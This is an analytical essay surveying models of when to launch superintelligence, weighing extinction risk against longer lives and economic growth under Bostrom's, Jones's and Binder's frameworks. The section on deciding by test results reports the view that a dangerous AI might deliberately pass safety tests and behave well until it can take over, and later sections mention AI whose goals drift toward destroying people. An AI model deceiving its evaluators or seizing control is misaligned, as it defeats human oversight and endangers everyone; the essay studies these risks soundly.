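People's interests conflict in ways that an average does not show. In the original model with 10% progress and a 50% starting risk, someone with ten years left would want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait about 13 years. The poor and the sick also have less to lose and more to gain than people with comfortable lives.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favors an earlier launch, since the old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer one. He argues that people in poor countries, though younger on average, still have fewer years left than people in rich countries, so their youth does not give them a reason to wait.

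The result depends on what counts as being badly off. If it means having few years left, the old deserve priority. If it means having a short life in total, he argues that people of around 80 in rich countries are the worst off, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Both measures favor speed. But on the "full cup" view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The young then have much more to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay before launch becomes significantly longer.

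Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He suspects that long life seems unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds said that if they had a year left, they would give up at most one month of it for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone would value their nine-hundredth year nearly as much as their thirtieth.

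It is also hard to decide who is worst off before knowing how the launch turns out. If it fails, the people with the shortest lives will be young children, who would probably have lived for decades without superintelligence. A view that gives priority to whoever actually ends up worst off would therefore be much more cautious than Bostrom's, which identifies the badly off by their prospects without it.

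He also expects the effects of people's concern for relatives to roughly cancel out. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models above, people can launch superintelligence today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system is technically ready to launch, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch.

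He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once it begins, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions, and may use its abilities to speed up their own work. However, researchers would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would slow.

In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year during a five-year Phase 1. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. A starting risk of 50% would develop like this:

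| Stage | Length | Transition risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system is ready | 5 years | 39% |
| First part of the pause | 3.6 months | 27% |
| Second part of the pause | 1 year | 20% |
| Third part of the pause | 5 years | 16% |

The first 3.6 months of the pause reduce the risk by more than the whole of Phase 1. The best pause in this case lasts 1.3 years, the point at which progress drops from 25% a year to 5%. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause often lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumed progress would slow. The exact lengths therefore reflect his assumptions, and the case for a short pause depends on whether late safety research would be as productive as he assumes.

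If late research is so much more productive, people also have a reason to reach Phase 2 sooner. In another scenario, Phase 1 would normally take twenty years, during which the risk would fall by 5% a year from an initial 50%. Under Bostrom's model, the best choice is to skip all twenty years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years, launching with a risk of about 26%. Taking the full twenty years and then pausing for 11 months would reduce the risk to about 10%, but at the model's death rate, two-fifths of the people now alive would have died by then. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before using it fully.

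In this scenario, the advantage of speed depends on the pause. The next table gives life expectancy with every year counted equally.

| | With the pause | Without the pause |
|---|---|---|
| System ready now | about 1,000 years | 700 years |
| System ready in twenty years | about 760 years | about 710 years |

If developers hurry and then fail to pause, people do slightly worse than if developers had taken twenty years and not paused either. Using actual death rates would improve the results of the slower route further. Anyone who follows Bostrom's advice to hurry therefore needs good reason to expect that companies will also follow his advice to pause. He notes that a leading developer could pause by itself only while its lead lasted, and that current leads are a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably require rivals or governments to cooperate.

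Other dangers could also grow during the pause, because systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start a major war. This would favor a shorter wait. When Bostrom doubles the background hazard during Phase 2, the best pause in the first scenario falls from 5.0 years to 1.3 if the starting risk is 95%, but stays at 1.3 years if it is 50%.

### Deciding by test results

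If the length of a pause is fixed in advance, researchers cannot adjust it in light of what they learn. In another version of the model, the true risk is unknown when the system becomes ready and is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time, while one with a risk of 20% usually passes. A few tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

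The best plan is then to launch early if the system repeatedly passes its tests and to wait longer if it fails. In the scenario with a five-year Phase 1, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where the system is ready immediately, Bostrom finds that testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%. Both changes improve the expected outcome, because people no longer wait years to make a fairly safe system slightly safer.

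Bostrom makes two generous assumptions. The first is that AI systems don't deceive the safety tests, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can take over. If such a system could deliberately pass the tests, repeated passes would be much weaker evidence of safety. The second is that whoever controls the launch would act on a bad result, and Bostrom calls their willingness to do so crucial.

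### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he lists many ways that attempts to pause, or to bring about a pause, could make matters worse. He leaves out the interests of future generations and questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He planned a companion analysis on the impersonal view but says he may never write it.

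He also told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible ethical outlook, worth studying separately before combining it with the rest. Readers have still taken the paper as a call to move faster. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom describes it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

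Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and the models give that last wish no weight. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. The omission is serious, because a person-affecting view that counted everything existing people care about would give humanity's survival some weight, though perhaps much less than the impersonal view does.

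Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference. One commenter reran the original model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,010 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Under the same assumption, every launch in Bostrom's first set of results came at least four years later.

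Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slight chances of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a gamble is worth taking only if it has at least a 3% chance of success, which rules out the slightest chances but not a 5% chance. A generation that took a 5% chance would very probably have prevented everyone since from living. Most people now alive would be glad that their ancestors had refused, though on a strict person-affecting view those ancestors would have had no reason to care about that.

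### Whether the launch would ever come

Another objection is that following the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose the model's optimal wait is three years. A year later, the population will include new people and have about the same average life expectancy, and only people alive at that time will count. According to the objection, running the model again would then give another three-year wait, and so on.

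The best wait depends on the current transition risk as well as life expectancy, and that risk falls every year, so rerunning the model later does not postpone the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. After five years, the risk is about 30% and the best wait is 4.4 years. The launch date is the same each time because the risk threshold for launching stays at 19%. People born during the wait do not change this unless they change the average death rate.

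The objection is more convincing if progress stalls. If research stops reducing the risk but officials keep expecting 10% progress next year, the risk stays at 50% and they will postpone the launch by another 9.4 years each time they reassess. They will stop postponing only if they accept that progress has ended. The threshold then rises to 97%, and under the model, the best choice is to launch immediately, even though the risk is still 50%.

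The people making the decision may also change. Bostrom describes a world in which they are always healthy and fairly young, so they prefer to wait for decades. When the planned launch date arrives, a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. In the basic model, this turnover alone would not delay the launch forever, because people with sixty years left also have a fixed risk threshold, about 13%. But if each new group insists on a lower risk than the last, the launch may never happen.

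Bostrom also compares the decision to launch to stepping into cold water. A swimmer may sincerely plan to go in and still decide, at every moment, to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion, sets the date. A rule announced in advance, such as launching once independent tests put the risk below a stated level, would make repeated delay harder, though a future government could still change the rule.

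### Whether medicine could save the same people

The remaining objection is to the 40-year figure. If medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence, people now alive would have much less reason to hurry. Bostrom admits that such a breakthrough could considerably postpone the best launch date, but a commenter complained that he models safety progress in great detail and never estimates how likely the breakthrough is over the next few decades.

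He gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence would then expose them to only about as much risk of death as they now face in under ten years, because five years at the old rate and 45 at a tenth of it are equivalent to 9.5 years at the old rate. The breakthrough need not have happened yet, as long as people could reliably foresee it.

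The timing formula shows how much is at stake. The next table keeps life expectancy after a successful launch at 1,400 years and varies only life expectancy without a launch.

| Life expectancy without superintelligence | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait from 50%, with 10% progress | Best wait from 50%, with 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 9.4 years | none |
| 100 years | 93% | 17 years | 8 years |
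| 200 years | 86% | 24 years | 56 years |

Better medicine therefore lengthens the best delay before building superintelligence, but medicine would have to improve far more to make permanent relinquishment attractive. On the person-affecting view, never building superintelligence would be better only if ordinary medicine could provide nearly everything superintelligence could, or if the transition risk stayed extremely high.

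Bostrom also tests an extreme case, in which deaths fall to the post-launch rate as soon as the system is ready, but launching it would still double the quality of life. If the system is ready today and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 with a 3% discount rate, and to about 15 with a 1.5% rate. If the initial risk is 80%, it grows from 6.3 years to 18 and 34 respectively. He describes the change at the 3% rate as "not dramatic", which is reasonable for a 50% risk but hard to accept for an 80% risk.

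He leaves the possibility out of the main results because he thinks death rates probably won't fall quickly. New treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world, and efforts to slow aging have made little progress so far. This argument is convincing for today's elderly, but less so for people in their twenties, who could wait forty years for a treatment and still benefit from it.

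Some commenters raised cronics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked for half of those who died, it would roughly halve the background hazard of permanent death, much like doubling life expectancy from 40 years to 80. Bostrom thinks current methods have at least a fair chance of preserving people well enough, but very few people sign up. He agrees that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would give people now alive a reason to wait longer. Narrow AI systems might speed up that medicine, which would reduce deaths today and could make a longer pause easier to accept.

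## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life, but many people also expect it to make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that wealth could justify. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also lengthens their lives.

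### A rule for when to stop

In Jones's simplest model, people decide in advance how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. After T years of AI, consumption is c = e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the value of living for a year at consumption c, with death counted as zero. The best T maximizes

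e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by e^(−δT) gives

g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), or equivalently u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ,

where u′(c) is the value of slightly more consumption. The left-hand side of the second equation, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and risks, with probability δ, a life worth v(c) times consumption. People should therefore run the AI until the value of a year of life equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. The size of the population and the length of the future cancel out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

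The value of a year of life is the best-measured number in the model. By standard American estimates, it is about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth rate for AI, 10% a year, since the United States has averaged about 2% for 150 years. He tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year and calls them "completely made up".

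Suppose first that value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount. Then v(c) = 6 + ln c. At 10% growth and 1% risk, people should continue until v(c) reaches 10, so ln c has to rise by 4. Consumption then grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

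If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so people should never start using the AI. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can confidently distinguish 1% from 2%. Below that threshold, a safer AI can lead people to accept more total risk because they use it for longer. At 0.5% a year, they would run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction.

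Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient, gamma, of 1. Gamma applies to consumption here, so it isn't comparable with the 0.26 that Bostrom applied to years of life. With a higher gamma, extra consumption loses its value faster, so people stop much sooner.

| Gamma | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
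|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

When gamma is above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, however high consumption rises. Economists call this bounded utility. With gamma at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that and 6.9 at ten times that, and its value approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit.

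Jones's second model uses this idea to compare adopting AI permanently with never adopting it. The extinction risk occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Combined with the death rate, this makes each year count for about 2% less than the one before.

Without AI, ordinary growth would slowly raise the value of a year from 6 toward 7, with an average of 6.5 over the discounted future. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, every year would be worth 7, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%. With gamma at 3, it is 2.6%. Growth of 10% a year would justify risks of 4.9% and 1.9% in these two cases, so going from very fast growth to infinite wealth adds little to the acceptable risk. But if gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite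 value, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing.

The break-even risk therefore depends heavily on gamma, which economists estimate from people's ordinary choices. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 and favor those above 1, in line with most of the estimates they cite. If gamma is 1.5, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would be about 17%, more than twice the figure for a gamma of 2. They also warn that a person's willingness to let consumption vary over time may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. The limit on utility is better supported than any exact break-even risk calculated from it.

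New products may raise the limit itself. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies growth and existential risk, points out that an infinitely rich person today can live better than one could a thousand years ago, because people have since invented better medicines, foods and electronics. If superintelligence doubled the limit from 7 to 14, the break-even risk in the example would rise from 7.1% to 54%. People should therefore accept little risk if they expect superintelligence only to multiply the things we already buy, but they have a reason to accept more if they expect it to create far better kinds of life.

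### Why longer lives matter more than money

An AI that could transform the economy might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that such an AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
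| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The percentages are break-even risks. Extra consumption can raise the value of a year only up to a limit, but longer life adds more years. When the death rate falls to 0.5%, each future year counts for about 1.5% less than the one before, rather than 2% less, which makes the whole future worth a third more. The lower death rate alone would justify a 25% risk, and the extra consumption adds only a few percentage points. If the death rate fell to the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes, the break-even risk with gamma at 2 would be about 50%.

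These results depend mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would halve the death rate. If narrow medical AI could halve it without superintelligence, the break-even risk would fall back to a few percent.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the break-even risk. When Jones cuts the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (the rate can be negative because he subtracts births), the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with gamma at 2, because more of the future is at stake and ordinary growth would make most of it rich anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. At the lower discount rate, halving the death rate reduces the total rate at which future years lose value from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth about 11 times as much.

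The 91% figure comes partly from counting the value of extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50%. The 91% figure requires an impersonal view on which a larger population is better. On a person-affecting view with no discounting, the second model would give about 52%.

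The forum essay *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* shows that the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on how we value additional people. In its example, AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is then 52% if every additional person counts equally, 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% under a formula with still faster diminishing returns.

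### Who would accept the gamble

Richer people have more to lose when they risk their lives, and an extra dollar is worth less to them. With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is a person's consumption relative to the average American's. For someone with half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption, so at 10% growth that person would start using AI at any yearly extinction risk below 4%. The limit is about 1.7% for the average American and about 0.8% for someone with twice the average consumption. People in poor countries might therefore accept risks that people in rich countries would refuse, provided that the growth reached them.

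Perhaps neither group will get to decide. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Even if they don't, competition could push them to take the same risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. So companies' decisions to build AI are poor evidence that the gamble is worthwhile, even for the companies.

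### Growth without AI, and safer AI after a pause

Jones's simplest model overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes that growth stops whenever the AI is off. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the extinction risk over time. With gamma at 1.01, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk people accept falls from about 31% to 14%. With gamma at 2, people should not use the AI at all.

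Part of the reason is that AI now adds eight percentage points to annual growth instead of ten. People also have more to lose, because life would keep improving without AI. If growth with AI is 30% a year, ordinary growth makes much less difference.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause to make AI safer before people use it. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and that the pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves the outcome only if extra consumption keeps much of its value, and if either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the delay does slightly more harm than good.

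He then lets people choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. His original results favored a pause only when safety improved quickly and people either had a low gamma or discounted the future very little. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results. The corrected results favor a pause in cases where the original ones did not. The model assumes that the necessary safety research gets done.

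### Risks that continue on either side

The second model treats the extinction risk from AI as a single gamble and assumes that humanity is otherwise safe from extinction. These two assumptions affect the answer in opposite directions.

Growiec and Prettner (updated April 2026) argue that an AI could serve people well at first and destroy them later. Its goals might change as it improves itself, or rapid growth might have side effects that it fails to correct. With gamma at 2 and no gain in lifespan, the break-even risk at launch for an AI that delivered infinite consumption would fall from 7.1% to 2.5% if the AI also left a 0.1% chance of extinction in every later year. The break-even risk would fall to zero if that yearly chance were about 0.15%.

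They conclude that if nobody can eliminate the risk, a planner acting for all humanity may prefer to give up AI that can do all human work. This conclusion reverses only if extra consumption has unlimited value. They also assume that a true growth explosion requires AI to take over the important decisions, because human managers and politicians would slow it down. If people could stay in charge and still get much of the growth, the choice between growth and safety would be less stark.

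In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Growth can bring solutions to existing dangers sooner and, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, make societies more willing to pay for safety. In their analysis, the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. In Jones's model, if other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and AI removed them, the break-even risk would rise from 7.1% to about 12%. These safety benefits strengthen the case for superintelligence only if it would make the world safer, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

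Another objection, from Thompson's (2026) *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is that Jones and others take for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. Thompson argues that it might leave people alive and productive because it could gain more by trading with or taxing them than by taking everything at once. If failure left everyone with half of today's consumption forever, a year would still be worth 5, and the break-even risk would rise from 7.1% to 25%.

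Thompson's argument depends on people producing something the superintelligence wants and cannot obtain more cheaply itself. Medieval lords needed their serfs to grow food, but a superintelligence with good robots might not need human workers. His model also does not estimate how often people would survive a loss of control.

### How much to spend on safety

Besides building AI or forgoing it, people can pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will be built and asks how much they should spend. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by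 reducing economic activity.

The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In his main case, the risk is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American annually, which would reduce the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive, and adding one future generation of the same size raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

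Jones took the value of a life from official practice, but he assumed the numbers for how effective safety spending is, and the result depends heavily on them. In the main case, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only about 30 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend would be zero. To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for effectiveness. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The average depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not an estimate of what safety research would achieve.

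Spending on safety research can also change whether AI is worth building. If the risk were 10% and research could eliminate up to half of it, enough spending might bring the risk below the 7.1% break-even level.

Gan measures what is lost by putting safety first in AI services instead of GDP. In his November 2026 model, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, only later. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can do this with a smaller share of its machines and use the rest for more safety research. In one scenario, this cuts the chance of permanently losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the AI services they would have received in the first two years, but over the first five years they lose only 13% of the services' value.

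If safety research is more productive, the company can spend just 7.5 months on it at the start, and customers lose 4.1%. This scenario relies on judgments, not measurements, from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If safety research is actually far less productive, the same plan would leave much more risk.

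## What waiting gains and what it risks

Gan's plan depends on a few months of safety research removing a lot of risk. A worldwide pause depends on much the same thing, but the world also has to survive its other dangers in the meantime. So the best length of delay depends on how fast safety improves and how dangerous life without superintelligence is.

### A model of humanity's survival

Bostrom's timing formula maximizes years of life for people who already exist. An earlier and simpler model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), deals only with whether humanity survives. Its background hazard, h, is the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity, not the chance that any one person dies. The transition risk, which is the chance that launching superintelligence destroys humanity, starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. In the model, a successful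 launch ends all further danger.

If the launch takes place after t years, humanity has to survive until then and the launch has to succeed. The chance of both is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

Let P be the transition risk at time t. Differentiating S(t), setting the result to zero and dividing by e^(−ht) gives

r × P − h × (1 − P) = 0, or equivalently P = h/(h + r).

The first term is how much risk a little more research would remove. The second is the chance that another disaster strikes first and prevents a launch that would have succeeded. Humanity should wait while P is above h/(h + r), and launch when P falls to that level.

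Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year (so r is about 0.105), and humanity faces an illustrative background hazard of 0.1% a year. The launch threshold is then 0.001/0.106, or about 0.94%, and the best wait is ln(0.20/0.0094)/0.105, or about 29 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%.

For the same starting risk and progress, Bostrom's model for existing people gives a wait of about eight months. Two people could therefore agree completely about AI and still disagree by 28 years about how long to wait, because one considers a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity during the wait and the other considers a 2.5% yearly risk of death for each living person.

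The longer wait of 29 years would be very hard on people now alive, since about 1.8 billion people would die in that time at today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day. But the 2.5% figure overstates early deaths. With the actual rate of about 0.8% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of up to about 11 years instead of eight months, which removes a good part of the disagreement.

Most of the benefit also comes early. Waiting ten years would achieve three-quarters of the gain from waiting 29 years, raising humanity's chance of survival to 92%. It would also be better for people now alive than an immediate launch. At today's death rate, an average person would have about an 86% chance of living to see a successful launch after ten years, compared with 80% if it happened now. A pause of about a decade is therefore easier to defend on both views than either extreme.

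### How dangerous the world is without superintelligence

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern (2007). That source is not very firm, because Stern assumed the figure for discounting the future in climate economics rather than measuring it. Over a century, a hazard of 0.1% a year amounts to a 9.5% chance of destruction.

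Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who estimated natural extinction risk at below 1 in 870,000 per year, based on the record of past catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically last. Almost all of a 0.1% hazard would therefore have to come from human activity, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, for which there is no comparable record.

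The next table shows the best wait from a 20% transition risk under different background hazards.

| Yearly hazard to humanity | Launch threshold with 10% progress | Best wait with 10% progress | Best wait with 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years | about 740 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 79 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | none |

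Cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% lengthens the best wait from 29 years to 51 and raises humanity's chance of survival from 96% to over 99%. This supports the advice in *how do ai timelines affect existential risk* to reduce all existential risks, not just the risk from AI. Preventing wars and pandemics would give safety researchers more time.

Even if research made the launch perfectly safe, waiting t years would be worse than launching at once when the chance of surviving the wait, e^(−ht), is less than the chance of surviving an immediate launch, 1 − p₀. With a 20% transition risk, waiting becomes worse after 223 years if the annual hazard is 0.1%, and after 22 years if it is 1%.

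Whoever decides may also face more danger than humanity does. Suppose a government believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and treats its own destruction as the end of everything it values. It would launch after eight years, at a transition risk of 8.7%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait another 21 years. If several governments could launch, the one that believes it is in the most danger might launch first.

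### Why "never" loses, and what would reverse that

Permanent relinquishment does very badly in Binder's model. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. Humanity is certain to be destroyed eventually, so even a launch with a 99% risk of failure gives it a better chance of a permanent future.

This result depends on counting only whether humanity reaches the safe state that a successful launch would bring, which gives no value to good centuries without superintelligence. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect another thousand years on average. That is a lot to lose if you doubt that a successful launch would bring millions of years.

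The result also assumes that the hazard never fades. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its current level each year. Other dangers would then have about a 9.5% chance of ever destroying humanity. If no amount of research could bring the transition risk below 20%, never launching would give humanity a 90.5% chance of survival, while launching would give it at most 80%. But if the hazard fell by only 0.2% of its current level each year, other dangers would have a 39% chance of eventually destroying humanity, and launching would be the better choice.

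Defending a permanent ban within this model, as Yampolskiy might, requires both a transition risk that stops falling and a world that otherwise becomes safe. A fading hazard is not enough by itself, because if research could keep reducing the transition risk toward zero, people could wait until the launch was safer than the dangers still ahead of them.

In this model, as in Thorstad's, superintelligence gives no protection if the old hazard continues after a successful launch. The only reason to want it would then be longer or richer lives.

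### When faster progress makes humanity safer

The hazard may depend on what technology people have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider dangers that persist as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, such as having nuclear weapons without reliable ways to prevent their use. Humanity has to pass through each level to reach the next, so faster progress means less time at every dangerous level. Speeding up therefore lowers the total risk if later levels become safe quickly enough; otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

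They illustrate the danger of standing still by imagining a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in nuclear war.

They then include governments that spend more on safety as their societies grow richer, so the annual risk of catastrophe rises at first and later falls. In an illustrative simulation, this risk is about 0.1% today and starts falling in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe permanently. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

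This benefit is real but small compared with what safety research might achieve. In the simulation, standing still for ten years at a 0.1% hazard would lower humanity's chances by a similar amount, about 0.6 percentage points. In the earlier example, ten years of safety progress would reduce the transition risk from 20% to 7%. Someone who fully accepts the case for growth can therefore still favor a pause if safety research is even roughly that productive.

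The benefit of speed may disappear if the danger comes from creating a technology instead of living with it. Suppose a series of experiments takes ten years and carries a 1% risk each year, for a total of 9.6%. If people do the same experiments in five years, the total depends on how the yearly risk responds:

| Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 9.6% |
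| 4% | 18.5% |

A yearly risk of 1.5% might be realistic if one safety measure could protect several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. A yearly risk of 4% might be realistic if inspectors could not keep up with the experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous for this type of danger, and that stopping altogether is safest. Launching superintelligence is mainly a danger of this type, so their first argument does not show that an earlier launch would be safer.

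Speeding up can also backfire if protection doesn't speed up along with the danger. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so advancing dangerous technology faster reduces humanity's chance of survival from a positive number to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect something similar from advanced AI. When technology speeds up, people and institutions have less time to respond to each development, just as if they had slowed down. If the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

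Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures against risk if they are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general. A pause limited to superintelligence might qualify if medicine, narrow AI and the rest of the economy kept advancing. It would be harder to justify on these grounds if most future growth depended on the systems it prohibited.

### Evidence on how fast safety improves

The 10% rate of progress in these examples is an assumption. Slower progress makes the best wait both longer and less useful. With a starting risk of 20%, a hazard of 0.1% a year and progress of 1% a year, the best wait lasts 79 years but raises humanity's chance of survival only from 80% to 84%.

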